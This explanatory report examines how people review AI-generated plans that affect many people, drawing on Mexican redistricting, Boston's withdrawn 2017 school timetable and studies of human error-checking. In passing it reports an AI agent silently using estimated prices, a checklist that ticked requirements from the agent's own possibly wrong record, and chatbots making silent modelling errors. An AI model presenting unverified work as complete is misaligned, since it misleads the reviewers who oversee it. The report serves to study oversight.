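# Human Review and Public Legitimacy of AI-Generated Plans That Affect Many People

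## What is an AI-generated high-impact plan, and what does reviewing one involve?

An AI-generated plan is a set of coordinated actions, rules or allocations whose content comes largely from an optimisation program, a learned model or a language model. Mexico's electoral map is a long-running example. Since 1996 an independent board, now the Instituto Nacional Electoral (INE), has set the criteria for the country's 300 single-member federal districts. A computer program then draws a first map, the political parties propose their own, and the board decides. *How does redistricting matter?* (Trelles, Altman and colleagues, 2022) reports 522 party counter-proposals in the 2013 round and 463 in the 2017 round. The board rejected the 2013 map, so Mexicans voted in 2015 in districts dating from 2004, and a new map followed in 2017.

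A plan is high-impact when it changes the rights, services, money or daily life of many people and is hard to reverse. Mexico's federal district map is one example. Each district holds about 420,000 inhabitants, according to the electoral newsletter *Democratic Integrity* (2023), and the current boundaries stay in use until after the 2030 census. School timetables and draft regulations can also qualify. The affected people are all those whose lives the plan changes, whether or not anyone consulted them. A reviewer is a person or body that examines the plan before it takes effect and can demand changes or refuse it. In Mexico, the board is the reviewer. The parties watch the process closely and submit hundreds of maps, but they only comment, because they have no vote.

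### How a plan differs from a decision about one person

Much government automation is used for decisions about individuals, such as whether an applicant gets a benefit or a taxpayer faces an audit. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, treat these decisions separately from policymaking. If an agency discovers that its system gave too little weight to some kind of evidence, they would have it reprocess every affected case and reverse the wrongful denials. This remedy suits individual decisions because each case can be corrected without disturbing the others.

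A plan rarely allows that, because its parts depend on each other. In November 2022, INE's local board in Veracruz proposed adding the municipality of Cuitláhuac to a different district. Such a move changes the population of two districts, and both must stay within 15% of the average.

The same is true of school timetables. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) uses a simplified case from San Francisco with ten schools, 5,857 students and three permitted start times: 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. Suppose that all ten principals, asked separately, have good reason to accept 8:40. The resulting plan would be unworkable because the district would have to transport every student at the same time, which the timetable is meant to prevent. A bad timetable also harms whole groups. An early start burdens all the families at a school, even though no single family can point to an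 error in its own file.

### The two kinds of planner

An optimisation program needs a list of the choices open to it, a set of constraints that no plan may break, and an objective function, the formula by which it scores candidate plans. In the San Francisco example the choice is a start time for each school, and the basic constraint is that each school gets exactly one. One imagined principal in the paper asks for two things: to keep down the largest number of students starting at the same time (call it L), and to keep down the average change from current start times (D), with L counting double. Once L and D are on a comparable scale, the program looks for the timetable with the lowest value of

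score = 2 × L + D

The principal also requires that Everett Middle School not start at 7:50. Before that constraint applies, ten schools with three options each give 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, timetables, and a computer can score all of them. With a hundred schools the count has 48 digits, so the program must use methods that rule out whole groups of timetables without scoring each one.

Such a program can guarantee at most that no permitted plan scores better. Anything the formula leaves out has no effect on the score, and somebody has to choose the "2" in front of L, which is a judgement about buses and families. Somebody also has to decide which goals are objectives and which are constraints. *Simulated Annealing and Artificial Bee Colony for the Redistricting Process in Mexico* describes the model that INE used between 2015 and 2017. Equal population and compact shape were objectives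 that the program could trade against each other, while contiguity, travel times and Indigenous population were hard constraints that every map had to meet. The two algorithms in the title improve a map by repeated trial and do not prove that a better one is impossible, so a party's counter-proposal can beat the program's map on the program's own score.

A language model, by contrast, generates text piece by piece from patterns learned from a very large body of writing. It can produce a strategy or a draft federal rule together with the reasons for it. The goal lies partly in the instructions and partly in the model's training, so there may be no formula for a reviewer to inspect. The model also generates the stated reasons, so they need checking too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these systems' abilities "jagged." Leading models answer expert-level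 science questions but still struggle with some simpler things, such as recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. The quality of one part of a plan is therefore only weak evidence of the quality of the next.

The two kinds are merging. Drossman and colleagues built agents in which a language model questions an official about the timetable, turns the answers into a mathematical model, runs the optimisation and explains the result. They tested this in nearly 3,500 conversations with another language model, which played a principal or a parent and had a hidden formula for its preferences. Extended dialogue led to the best available timetable 65% of the time, compared with 17% for a single exchange, even when the simulated stakeholder tried to give all the relevant information at the start. The result supports the view that people's goals come out gradually, but it is weak evidence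 of how real parents would fare. "Best" also means best for one simulated stakeholder, whereas a real timetable has thousands of stakeholders with conflicting wishes. The researchers also found that general-purpose chatbots writing their own code sometimes made silent modelling errors, which a reviewer who reads only the chatbot's explanation could easily miss.

### Where people can intervene

A planning system can run from data to finished plan without a pause. Cohen and colleagues use the term "governance seams" for breaks that designers build into such a process so that outsiders can see what is happening and act on it. Mexico's latest redistricting has many of these breaks, and the agreement in which INE (2022) approved the federal map lists them with their dates.

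The earliest point for review is when the goal is set. The board approved the criteria and their order of priority in August 2021, more than three months before the program delivered its first maps. A change at this stage alters every map that follows, so an hour of scrutiny probably has more effect here than at any later stage. Some citizens challenged the criteria in court, but the federal electoral tribunal dismissed their claims in October 2021.

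The next step is to review the evidence. INE took its population figures from the 2020 census. Before the program ran, it approved each state's catalogue of municipalities and voting sections, the units that make up the map. An error in those catalogues would have appeared in every version of the map.

Reviewers can then compare alternatives. For the local districts of the state of Campeche, a table in INE's *Escenarios locales que propondrá la DERFE a la JGE (Bloque 1)* (2022) compares the program's map, which has a cost score of 9.06 (lower is better), with a version backed by several parties at 9.23 and another, drawn under one of the board's special criteria, at 9.33. All three have 13 Indigenous districts and none outside the permitted population range. Reviewers can see how much worse each alternative scores than the program's map and ask whether local reasons justify the difference.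 Outsiders have not always been able to follow that bargaining, since parties and experts fine-tuned earlier maps in private, as Trelles, Altman and colleagues report in *No Accountability without Transparency and Consistency* (2021). For the latest round, INE issued rules on publishing the parties' proposals.

Consultation is an organised chance for affected people to comment on a plan that someone else will decide on. INE took the first maps to Indigenous and Afro-Mexican communities, provided materials in Indigenous languages, and had a university institute observe. The communities' opinions did not bind the board because, according to INE, communities may ask for opposite things and the main purpose of redistricting is to balance population.

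Approval came in December 2022. An approving body may reject a plan for reasons that have little to do with its quality, as seems to have happened in 2013. A former president of the board told Trelles and colleagues that one party, the PAN, had pressed for delay because it expected to lose seats under the new map. Trelles and colleagues applied the 2015 votes to the rejected map and found that the PAN would have won the same 55 district seats it won under the old one. The account of the PAN's motive comes from that one official.

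After approval, review continues through monitoring, which means watching what the plan does once it is in force, and through appeals. Mexico redraws its districts after each ten-yearly census, which corrects problems slowly, while appeals are faster. Two parties challenged the map for Jalisco, and the electoral tribunal upheld it in TEPJF's *SUP-RAP-307/2022 y SUP-RAP-325/2022* (2022). *Democratic Integrity* reports that no party filed a complaint against the new electoral map, but because of the Jalisco case, that cannot be true of every map in that round.

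### Five kinds of flaw

What a reviewer should look for, and whether a reviewer can find it alone, depends on what is wrong with the plan.

| Flaw | Hypothetical case in a school timetable | What an expert can find at a desk | What needs other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | Enrolment figures are two years old | Conflicts with official records | Facts that nobody has recorded |
| Wrong goal | The formula minimises bus costs, although the district promised teenagers later starts | A mismatch between the formula and the written mandate | Whether the mandate itself is what people want |
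| Missing constraint | One school shares its hall with an evening clinic | Limits set down in laws, contracts and plans | Limits known only to those who live with them |
| Unfair spread of costs | Most of the early starts fall on poorer neighbourhoods | Who gains and who loses, if the data record the groups | Whether the losers have good reason to object |
| Lack of authority or consent | The office that ran the program has no power over school hours | Whether the law gives the office that power | Whether those bound by the plan accept it |

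Desk review is strongest on false facts and questions of legal authority, where reviewers have a document to check against. It is weakest on missing constraints, because a timetable that ignores the clinic looks the same as one for a school that has no clinic. Knowledge of these constraints is also scattered among different people. In one of the sample conversations that Drossman and colleagues print, the principal doesn't know whether schools share bus routes but is sure that families at the school dread an earlier start time. A transport planner might well know the routes but not how the families feel. Cohen and colleagues make a related complaint about regulation in general, that relying exclusively on technical expertise crowds out what affected people know.

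Different flaws need different repairs. Staff can correct a false figure or add a missing constraint and run the program again, although the new plan may then move schools that nobody had complained about. If the goal is wrong, the work has to start over. If the burdens are spread unfairly, the plan may need different weights, or people may need compensation outside it. If the plan lacks authority or consent, running the program again won't help, and a different decision-maker or process is needed. An otherwise sound plan can still fail for this last reason, as the Boston school timetable did when, according to Drossman and colleagues, people felt excluded from making it.

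### Legitimacy and automation bias

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which rests on people's participation in a decision and the government's responsiveness to them, from output legitimacy, which rests on results. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010), Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which rests on the quality of the process between the two. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019), Schmidt and Wood judge that quality by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness.

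Many scholars hold that good results can make up for limited participation, and that wide participation can make up for poor results. Schmidt and Wood report that throughput, the quality of the process, works differently. A good process cannot make up for a lack of participation or for bad results, but a bad process can cast doubt on both. They were writing about the European Union, but if the point also applies to AI-generated plans, it limits what an agency gains by publishing its code and keeping careful records. Those steps improve throughput but do not give people a say in the plan's goal.

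A decision has perceived legitimacy when people regard it as rightful, whether or not it is. Cohen and colleagues call this "descriptive" legitimacy and distinguish it from "normative" legitimacy, which depends on whether an institution acts in line with the reasons for giving it power. They warn that public perception is unstable and open to manipulation, so a favourable poll does not prove that a plan is rightful. A legitimacy failure occurs when people refuse a plan, a court strikes it down or its sponsors abandon it, because the people bound by it or the court find that it was not properly made or justified.

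Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can turn review into rubber-stamping, which is approval without an examination that could have led to refusal. For decisions about individuals, Cohen and colleagues suggest that human experts should audit a share of the cases without seeing the system's recommendations. A plan such as a timetable or an electoral map is harder to sample in this way. To judge it without relying on the machine's version, a reviewer needs an alternative plan for comparison, which someone has to draw up.

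## Why does a planning system miss things that affected people notice?

An alternative plan helps a reviewer only if the comparison covers the right things. If the objective function omits a harm, an optimisation program will allow any amount of that harm in exchange for a small gain in something the function includes. This can happen even when the data and code are correct. It is usually called objective misspecification, meaning that the objective function doesn't match the wishes of the people who ordered the plan or have to live with it.

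Planners who work by hand make the same omissions, but they usually do less damage. Many American school districts draw their bus routes by hand. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) point out in *From School Buses to Start Times* that these districts can barely work out what a new set of start times would cost, so keeping the existing timetable is often the only practical choice. This difficulty protected families from disruption, although nobody had written that protection down. Software that can change start times at a hundred schools at once removes the protection, so its formula now has to account for disruption.

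### Putting a price on disruption

Take an invented school district that has to choose between two timetables. Plan A saves $5 million a year and moves 20,000 pupils by one hour a day. Plan B saves $3 million a year and moves 5,000 pupils by half an hour. One way to score them is

score = savings − w × disruption

Disruption here means the number of pupils who move, multiplied by the hours each pupil's day shifts. Plan A causes 20,000 pupil-hours of disruption and plan B causes 2,500. The weight w is how many dollars a year the district would give up to spare one pupil a one-hour shift.

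| Value of w | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5.0m | $3.0m | A |
| $50 | $4.0m | $2.9m | A |
| $114 | $2.7m | $2.7m | Tie, nearly |
| $200 | $1.0m | $2.5m | B |
| $300 | −$1.0m | $2.25m | B |

Plan A saves $2 million more than plan B but causes 17,500 more pupil-hours of disruption, so plan B is better if w is above about $114 per pupil-hour. Over a 180-day school year, that is about 63 cents a day for each pupil whose day moves by an hour. If w is above $250, plan A is worse than leaving the timetable alone. A district that leaves disruption out of the formula has set w to zero, intentionally or not, and few officials would defend that value to a parent who asked about it.

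Even with a weight for disruption, the formula can treat unequal harms as equal. Suppose plan C shifts the school day by half an hour for 10,000 pupils, and plan D shifts it by two and a half hours for 2,000. Both cause 5,000 pupil-hours of disruption, so they get the same score. Yet most families under plan C could leave home a little earlier or later, while some under plan D would have to pay for childcare or change jobs. If the planners square each shift before adding them up, plan C scores 2,500 and plan D 12,500, which makes the program less likely to choose D. They could also set a hard limit, so that no school's hours shift by more than an hour. Both fixes depend on someone knowing that harm grows faster than the length of the shift, and the families are the most likely to know this.

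### How Boston drew up its timetable

Boston went through all of this in 2017, when its school district, Boston Public Schools, was spending more than 10% of a $1 billion budget on transport. The district staggered its schools' start times so that it could use each bus several times a morning. Most schools still had the times set by a 1990 policy. That policy also required the district to rotate the times every five years, but the district never did.

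Bertsimas and his two doctoral students, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), won the district's contest for a better way to route its buses. Their program assigns pupils to stops and links the stops into trips. It then prepares several sets of trips for each school and picks the combination that best lets buses serve one school after another, because the cheapest routes for one school may tie up buses that another school needs. By the team's count, the program could serve the city with 530 buses, while the routes staff had drawn by hand needed 650. The district cautiously took 50 buses off the road that autumn.

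The start-time model builds on those routes. For two trips that one bus might make in a row, it takes the gap between the end of the first and the start of the second, and gives the pair a cost:

cost = (gap − limit) ÷ limit

The limit is the longest gap for which reusing a bus is still worthwhile. A bus that can go straight on scores −1, where lower is better, and the score rises to 0 when the gap reaches the limit. With a limit of 30 minutes, a 10-minute gap scores −0.67. The sum of these scores, with a correction that keeps start times spread across the morning, roughly measures how well a timetable lets the district reuse its buses. The team added the district's other goals, each multiplied by a weight the district chose. The program improves a timetable by picking a few schools at random, finding the best times for them while the others stay fixed, and repeating this until it finds no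 further gains.

The goals came from a public engagement process that began in 2016. Bertsimas and colleagues list four:

- as many high school pupils as possible should start after 8:00
- as few elementary pupils as possible should finish after 4:00
- schools with many special-needs pupils should have priority
- the savings on buses should go into classrooms

The district also wanted to meet all four aims equitably. The aim for high schools was based on medical research linking early starts for teenagers to poor sleep, weaker grades and depression.

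Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a set of slides for the School Committee, which sets policy for the city's schools, lists 17 consultation events in the month up to 15 November. They included a meeting of principals, a meeting of teachers' union members and the committee's own session. More than 300 people took part, an average of roughly 18 per event, in a district with 125 schools. In a survey, 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff rated start times from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale of 1 to 7. Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but opinions differed widely even among parents at the same school. The district concluded that no timetable could satisfy everyone and gave up on maximising average preference.

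On 6 December the committee voted unanimously for the new policy, which set out the principles that future timetables should follow. The committee's chairman told WBZ NewsRadio 1030 that the feedback he had personally received was "extremely positive" and that people wanted a change (*New School Start End Times Approved In Boston*, 2017). Metro's *BPS approves change to school start times* reports that the MIT team was still helping to finalise the schedules after the vote. Families had therefore had their say on the aims, and the committee had approved them, before a final timetable existed. The list of new times came out the evening after the vote.

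The plan changed the times of 105 of the 125 schools, or 84%, NBC Boston reported. The median change was one hour, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reports that seventeen schools, most of them for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier, and five would open at least two hours later. It also reports that the school day at the Mendell Elementary School in Roxbury would end at 1:55 instead of 4:10. Some schools would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30.

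The timetable did very well on the goals in the formula. The share of high school pupils who started before 8:00 would have fallen from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils who finished after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. The district expected to save a further $12 million a year.

A petition against the plan had more than 4,500 signatures within three days and, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), nearly 9,000 in two weeks. Opponents packed a committee meeting, carrying signs such as "Families over algorithms", and about 80 people testified against the schedule. On 22 December, 15 days after the list came out, Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew it. In a letter printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that the schedule would have met its academic goals but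 had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended."

### What the formula left out

Before the protests, officials had reported that most schools would have to change their start times, some by two hours or more, as the law professor Ellen Goodman recounts in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. The model could have limited these shifts. In their technical appendix, Bertsimas and colleagues list a penalty for moving a school away from its current time among the goals they explored with the district, but they don't state whether the final plan used it. Since most schools moved, and half of the changes were an hour or more, any weight on that penalty was probably small compared with the weights on the other goals. Staff could calculate the size of each shift, but they had no good estimate of how much an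 hour's change would matter to a family.

Bertsimas and colleagues found that Boston could reduce both early high school starts and late elementary finishes "at little to no cost," but this covered only the costs in the model, chiefly the cost of running buses. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision To Change Start Times* (2017) reported parents' objection that earlier finishes would pass the cost of after-school care to them. The parents' group QUEST circulated one mother's figures for a local YMCA, where care for two children from 3:25 to 6:00 cost more than $700 a month, a third of the monthly income of a family of four at the poverty line. A child who finished at 1:55 would need about four hours of care until 6:00 instead of two and a half. Nobody seems to have compared the total of these bills with the $12 million in savings, so it is impossible to tell how much of that sum was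 a saving for the city as a whole and how much was a transfer from parents to the district.

Families with several children had a different problem. The formula scored schools, but a household may have children at three schools, each with its own start time. Some parents found that they would have to get their children out of the door over 90 minutes and keep track of three bus schedules. The plan did not take account of this or of whether parents could get to work on time, according to MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools*. The model already included penalties for pairs of schools, which the team used, for example, to keep large neighbouring high schools from letting out at the same moment. The team could have added a similar penalty for pairs of schools that shared many families, if someone had thought to ask for one.

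The survey couldn't fill these gaps because it asked people how they felt about each start time, not what problems a change would cause them. Some people rate everything high and others rate everything low, so Bertsimas and colleagues rescaled each person's answers to make their favourite time count as 1 and their least favourite as 0. But if 7:15 is the worst option for two parents, it then counts as 0 for both, even if one would only be annoyed and the other would lose a job. Because some schools had few replies, the team also added three imaginary parents with the citywide average opinion to each school's results. Where only three real parents had answered, the imaginary ones supplied half of the parents' score. Both steps are sensible ways to clean up a noisy survey, but they make it harder to see when a small group stands to lose a great deal.

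The pupils of the Henderson School in Dorchester were such a group. The school runs from kindergarten through high school and teaches children with special medical and behavioural needs alongside everyone else. The new timetable moved its opening from 8:30 to 7:15. WBUR described a three-year-old pupil there who was fed overnight through a tube and travelled to school with a walker and a nurse. Her family needed almost two hours to get out of the house. The 7:15 opening conflicted with two of the district's own aims, since it had promised to make exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils and wanted high schools to start later. One mother asked whether anybody had stopped to think that the school might need to be exempted.

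How the district wrote its promise into the model may explain what happened. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, the team handled special needs by raising a preference score for schools with many such pupils, which let the program trade the promise off against other goals. A hard constraint, such as "no school with this many medically fragile pupils may open before 8:00", would have prevented the outcome. Families at the Henderson could have told officials whether they understood the promise as a goal or a hard constraint. After the announcement, the district's website suggested after-school programs, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but did not offer to rerun the program for a single school.

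### Was a fair plan defeated, or did it ignore real hardship?

Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, first sided with the protesters and co-signed a newspaper article criticizing how the district had made its decision. He partly changed his mind after meeting the researchers, who showed him a photograph of the protest in which nearly everyone was white, although white families made up only about 15% of the public school population. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito concluded that the new timetable was better for most people and was "biased" mainly against families who already had good start times. He suspected that those who stood to gain had paid less attention.

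The old timetable supports this view. Under it, 10% of white pupils started before 8:00, compared with 30% of Black pupils, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*. Bertsimas and colleagues found that high school pupils from poor families were more likely than others to start before 7:30, and some studies they cite suggest that early starts harm poor pupils most. The district's equity analysis, as Goodman summarises it, found that the new plan would give about 54% of pupils in each major racial and ethnic group a start between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old times, the highest share in any group was 39%, among white pupils.

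But a photograph of a protest shows only who came, and parents with inflexible jobs are the least likely to come to a weekday meeting. Groups that spoke for minority families also opposed the plan. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, joined a lawyers' committee and an East Boston community council in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*. They argued that parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with fixed hours, so a school day that ends at 1:15 or 1:55 hurts them more, even if the district distributes such days evenly. The groups did support later starts for high schools, and they repeated that support after the withdrawal in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times*. The Dorchester Reporter also reported complaints from parents and teachers in Mattapan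 and Dorchester, where many of the city's Black families live.

The civil rights groups' figures seem to contradict the district's. The groups calculated that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils, and almost 80% of Asian ones, would start before 8:00 or after 9:00. The district probably counted pupils of all ages, while the civil rights groups counted only the youngest. High schools moved into the popular slot and many elementary schools moved out of it, so the average could improve for every racial group while younger children in each group did worse. The average was a poor measure of hardship anyway, because a five-year-old who finishes school at two in the afternoon can't go home alone as a 15-year-old can.

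A deeper disagreement was about how to share a burden fairly. The district compared start times across racial groups, but that check is enough only if an early finish is about equally hard on every family, which the civil rights groups denied. This was the most important objection about fairness, and the district had little evidence to answer it because the planners knew least about the families it concerned. Fewer people had replied to the district's survey at schools with many disadvantaged pupils, and Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether richer and poorer households wanted different times for their younger children.

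Another possible explanation is poor communication. Ito thought that people would have accepted the timetable if they had understood its purpose, and the transport director of the nearby city of Lowell told MuckRock much the same. The *Boston Globe* later published a simulation that let readers try out the trade-offs, but by then the plan had been dropped, so nobody knows whether it would have changed minds. Goodman concedes that the change may have been unacceptable to too many families however well the district explained it. A clear explanation would have helped parents who misunderstood the plan, but not those who already understood that their child would finish at 1:55.

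On balance, hardship explains the plan's failure better than the protesters' privilege does. It accounts for the civil rights groups' opposition, which privilege does not, and it fits the superintendent's own reason for withdrawing the plan. Ito's account is more persuasive about the consequences of the withdrawal, which left in place a timetable that favoured white and wealthier pupils. The teachers' union welcomed the decision but noted that it was bad news for schools that ended after 4:10 and for families who had looked forward to later high school starts.

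Neither the district nor the protesters knew how much it would cost to limit changes in start times. High schools and elementary schools shared buses, so starting the high schools later without moving the younger children would have cost money. Ito mentions that the researchers could have added constraints to rule out extremes such as a 1:30 finish. Goodman adds that they could have given stability more weight, though she thinks this would have made the timetable less equitable. Bertsimas and colleagues published a curve showing that each extra point of overall satisfaction with start times could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars, but they published no such curve for disruption. A two-hour limit on changes would have been an easy choice for the district if it had cost $1 million of the $12 million in savings, but harder for the protesters to argue for if it had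 cost $11 million.

### Stanford's vaccine queue and Louisville's buses

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a university hospital system in California, used a scoring formula to decide which staff would get the first Covid-19 vaccines. The formula left out nearly all of the hospital's residents, qualified doctors still training in a specialty, though many were treating Covid patients in person. It gave points for age and for the risk in a person's department. Residents are mostly young, and they rotate between departments, so they had no fixed workplace to enter. The hospital apologised after the residents protested.

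Each factor in that formula made sense on its own, since older people were at greater risk from the disease and some departments were more dangerous than others. The fault appeared only when the formula was applied to residents, whom the designers did not have in mind. A reviewer at a desk could have found this fault, unlike the hardship in Boston, by sorting the proposed list by job title and checking how many residents were near the top. A resident could have found it sooner, since anyone who changes department every few weeks would have asked what to put down as a place of work.

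Parents in Boston had objected to a timetable on paper, but Louisville's plan failed in operation because the buses could not keep to the timetable. In August 2023 Jefferson County Public Schools, which serves the city, began the school year with new start times and with bus routes it had drawn up with help from the routing company AlphaRoute. The district was short of drivers and needed to cover its schools with fewer routes. On the first day some children did not get home until late in the evening, and the district closed its schools for several days to repair the system.

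Routing programs rely on estimates of how long each drive and stop will take, but actual times usually vary more than the estimates allow. In their Boston work, Bertsimas and colleagues treated travel times as fixed and known. They allowed for traffic by having buses reach some schools 10 or 15 minutes before classes began, and conceded that no bus system can always be on time. Even so, MuckRock reported that Boston's new superintendent complained of persistently late buses two years after the program went into use. When one bus serves three schools in a row, a delay at the first carries over to the second and third. Tighter schedules save more buses but leave less time to absorb such delays.

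A reviewer in an office can confirm that no route puts a bus in two places at once and can test what happens to the later runs if every stop takes two minutes longer. The drivers are best placed to judge whether two minutes is realistic, since they know which turns a full-size bus can't make and how long it takes to seat a busload of small children who have never ridden one. Rehearsing the routes with those drivers before the first day of school would have been the most direct way to find out.

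## How well do human reviewers find the errors in a plan?

Drivers might have warned Louisville that its bus routes were too tight, but office workers review most plans. Researchers have only recently begun to test how well such people check AI-written plans. The tests use short office tasks instead of public plans, and participants still miss a large share of the errors.

### Errors planted in a plan

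Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to plan review. They recruited 214 people online in Britain and the United States for five writing tasks, such as analysing customers' reviews of an app and tidying up the minutes of a city council meeting. For each task, an AI assistant showed a plan of four to six steps and then a draft that followed it. The researchers planted an error in three of the five plans. One had a step that was wrong for the task, one lacked a necessary step, and one had irrelevant extra steps. Participants said how ready the work was and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error.

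Before giving a final verdict, most participants had to answer questions designed to make them stop and think. One group said what the AI had assumed when it chose a particular step. Another group picked the most important step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked a "Proceed" button.

Participants judged sound plans correctly more often than flawed ones. The group that looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback and accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but its lead was statistically significant only over the "what if" group, which did worst, and not over the control group. This weakens the paper's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance."

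A statistical model in the paper's appendix, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, puts the assumptions group's accuracy at 33%, the lowest of the four groups, compared with 52% for the control group. The model also reverses the ranking of the tasks, so the researchers may have coded right and wrong answers the wrong way round. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is better evidence of how the questions change people's behaviour than of how many more errors the questions help them find.

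The change in behaviour was clear in interviews with 12 other people, who thought aloud as they worked. Five of them went straight to the draft, and seven opened the source material only after the AI had produced its plan and draft. The questions prompted people to return to steps and documents they had skipped. One participant, asked about assumptions, noticed that the plan favoured one stakeholder's perspective over another's, which the task description had not called for. A reviewer of a public plan should hope to catch this kind of problem. In the main experiment, participants rated the double exercise as the most helpful, yet it did not significantly improve their accuracy, so a reviewer's feeling that a checking procedure works is poor evidence that it does.

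### Checking an agent's finished work

An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task by itself, for example by searching websites. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used errors the agent had actually made.

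One task in the first study was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

In the second study, people judged finished answers using one of three displays. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to the evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. People who missed an error often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, so they seem to have judged the method instead of the result.

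The third study compared the agent's usual interface with a new one that included the checklist. Participants had about five minutes per answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the usual one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. Those who found an error took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the usual one. But when people missed an error, they were more confident in their verdict with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the usual one.

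The new interface made participants faster and more confident, but the paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy rose only because they wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one.

The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed to this. They were based on the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a tick. An agency would create the same problem if it gave reviewers a compliance table that the planning system had filled in.

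### Which errors get through

In the largest of the recent experiments, how well people found errors depended heavily on the type of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports to 2,784 people in the United States. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models make.

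Participants caught 82% of slips in the suggestions, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of errors in which a suggestion gave a real figure from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to understand the rules about which emissions count to spot, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

An enrolment figure that is two years old is an error of the first sort, and so are the invented sources found in some published plans. The 7:15 opening of Boston's Henderson School was more like a breach of the rules. Even if every number in the timetable was correct, a reviewer trying to catch the problem would have had to remember the district's promise about medically fragile pupils and apply it to that school.

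The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment for two other results. Participants corrected fewer errors when they had to supply the right figure themselves, and people who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did. The sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions, but they were more accurate overall. A bonus for the best performers made no difference. People whose first three suggestions were all wrong were no better at catching later errors.

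An error can also be an omission. In an older study, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts marked up passages of text, some of them with suggestions from a program. Of the items the program missed, the typical expert working with suggestions marked 58%, compared with 74% for the typical expert working without them. The suggestions apparently drew people's attention to what was already marked. These experts had the full text in front of them, whereas a reviewer of Boston's timetable could not have learned from it when any parent's shift began.

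### Does requiring human oversight make things worse?

Before most of this research, the legal scholar Ben Green argued that a human check can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and manuals, on how people should oversee these algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, which an agency can get around by having an employee approve every output. Others call for officials to use their discretion or to exercise "meaningful" oversight.

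Green first argues that people can't do what these policies ask of them. They follow bad advice, and when they override a system they usually make the result worse. Judges in several parts of the United States, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial and detained them instead. Explaining the system's output does not solve the problem, because explanations can increase people's trust in wrong outputs as well as correct ones.

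In the second step, Green argues that if oversight fails to catch errors, a rule requiring it gives officials and the public a false sense of security, so they accept systems they would otherwise have questioned. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who approved the output instead of the leaders who chose the system. Green would require agencies to justify in writing their use of an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and would not let them use the algorithm until that justification had passed public review.

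Green was writing about systems that give an output on a single case, such as a defendant's risk score. He explicitly distinguishes this from public task forces and other institutions that govern algorithms. Reviewing a plan before it takes effect is closer to the remedy he proposes than to the practice he criticizes. But the second step of his argument applies to plans if the reviewer has no realistic chance to refuse. A school board that receives a finished timetable two days before the deadline can do little except endorse it.

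The best evidence against the first step comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. In 2016, a program began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each family, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how staff responded to these errors, using data on 11,802 calls from before and after the program's introduction.

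The program flagged the riskiest calls for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls. They were less likely to investigate calls that the program should not have flagged, but still investigated 57% of them, although some of those families may have needed a visit anyway.

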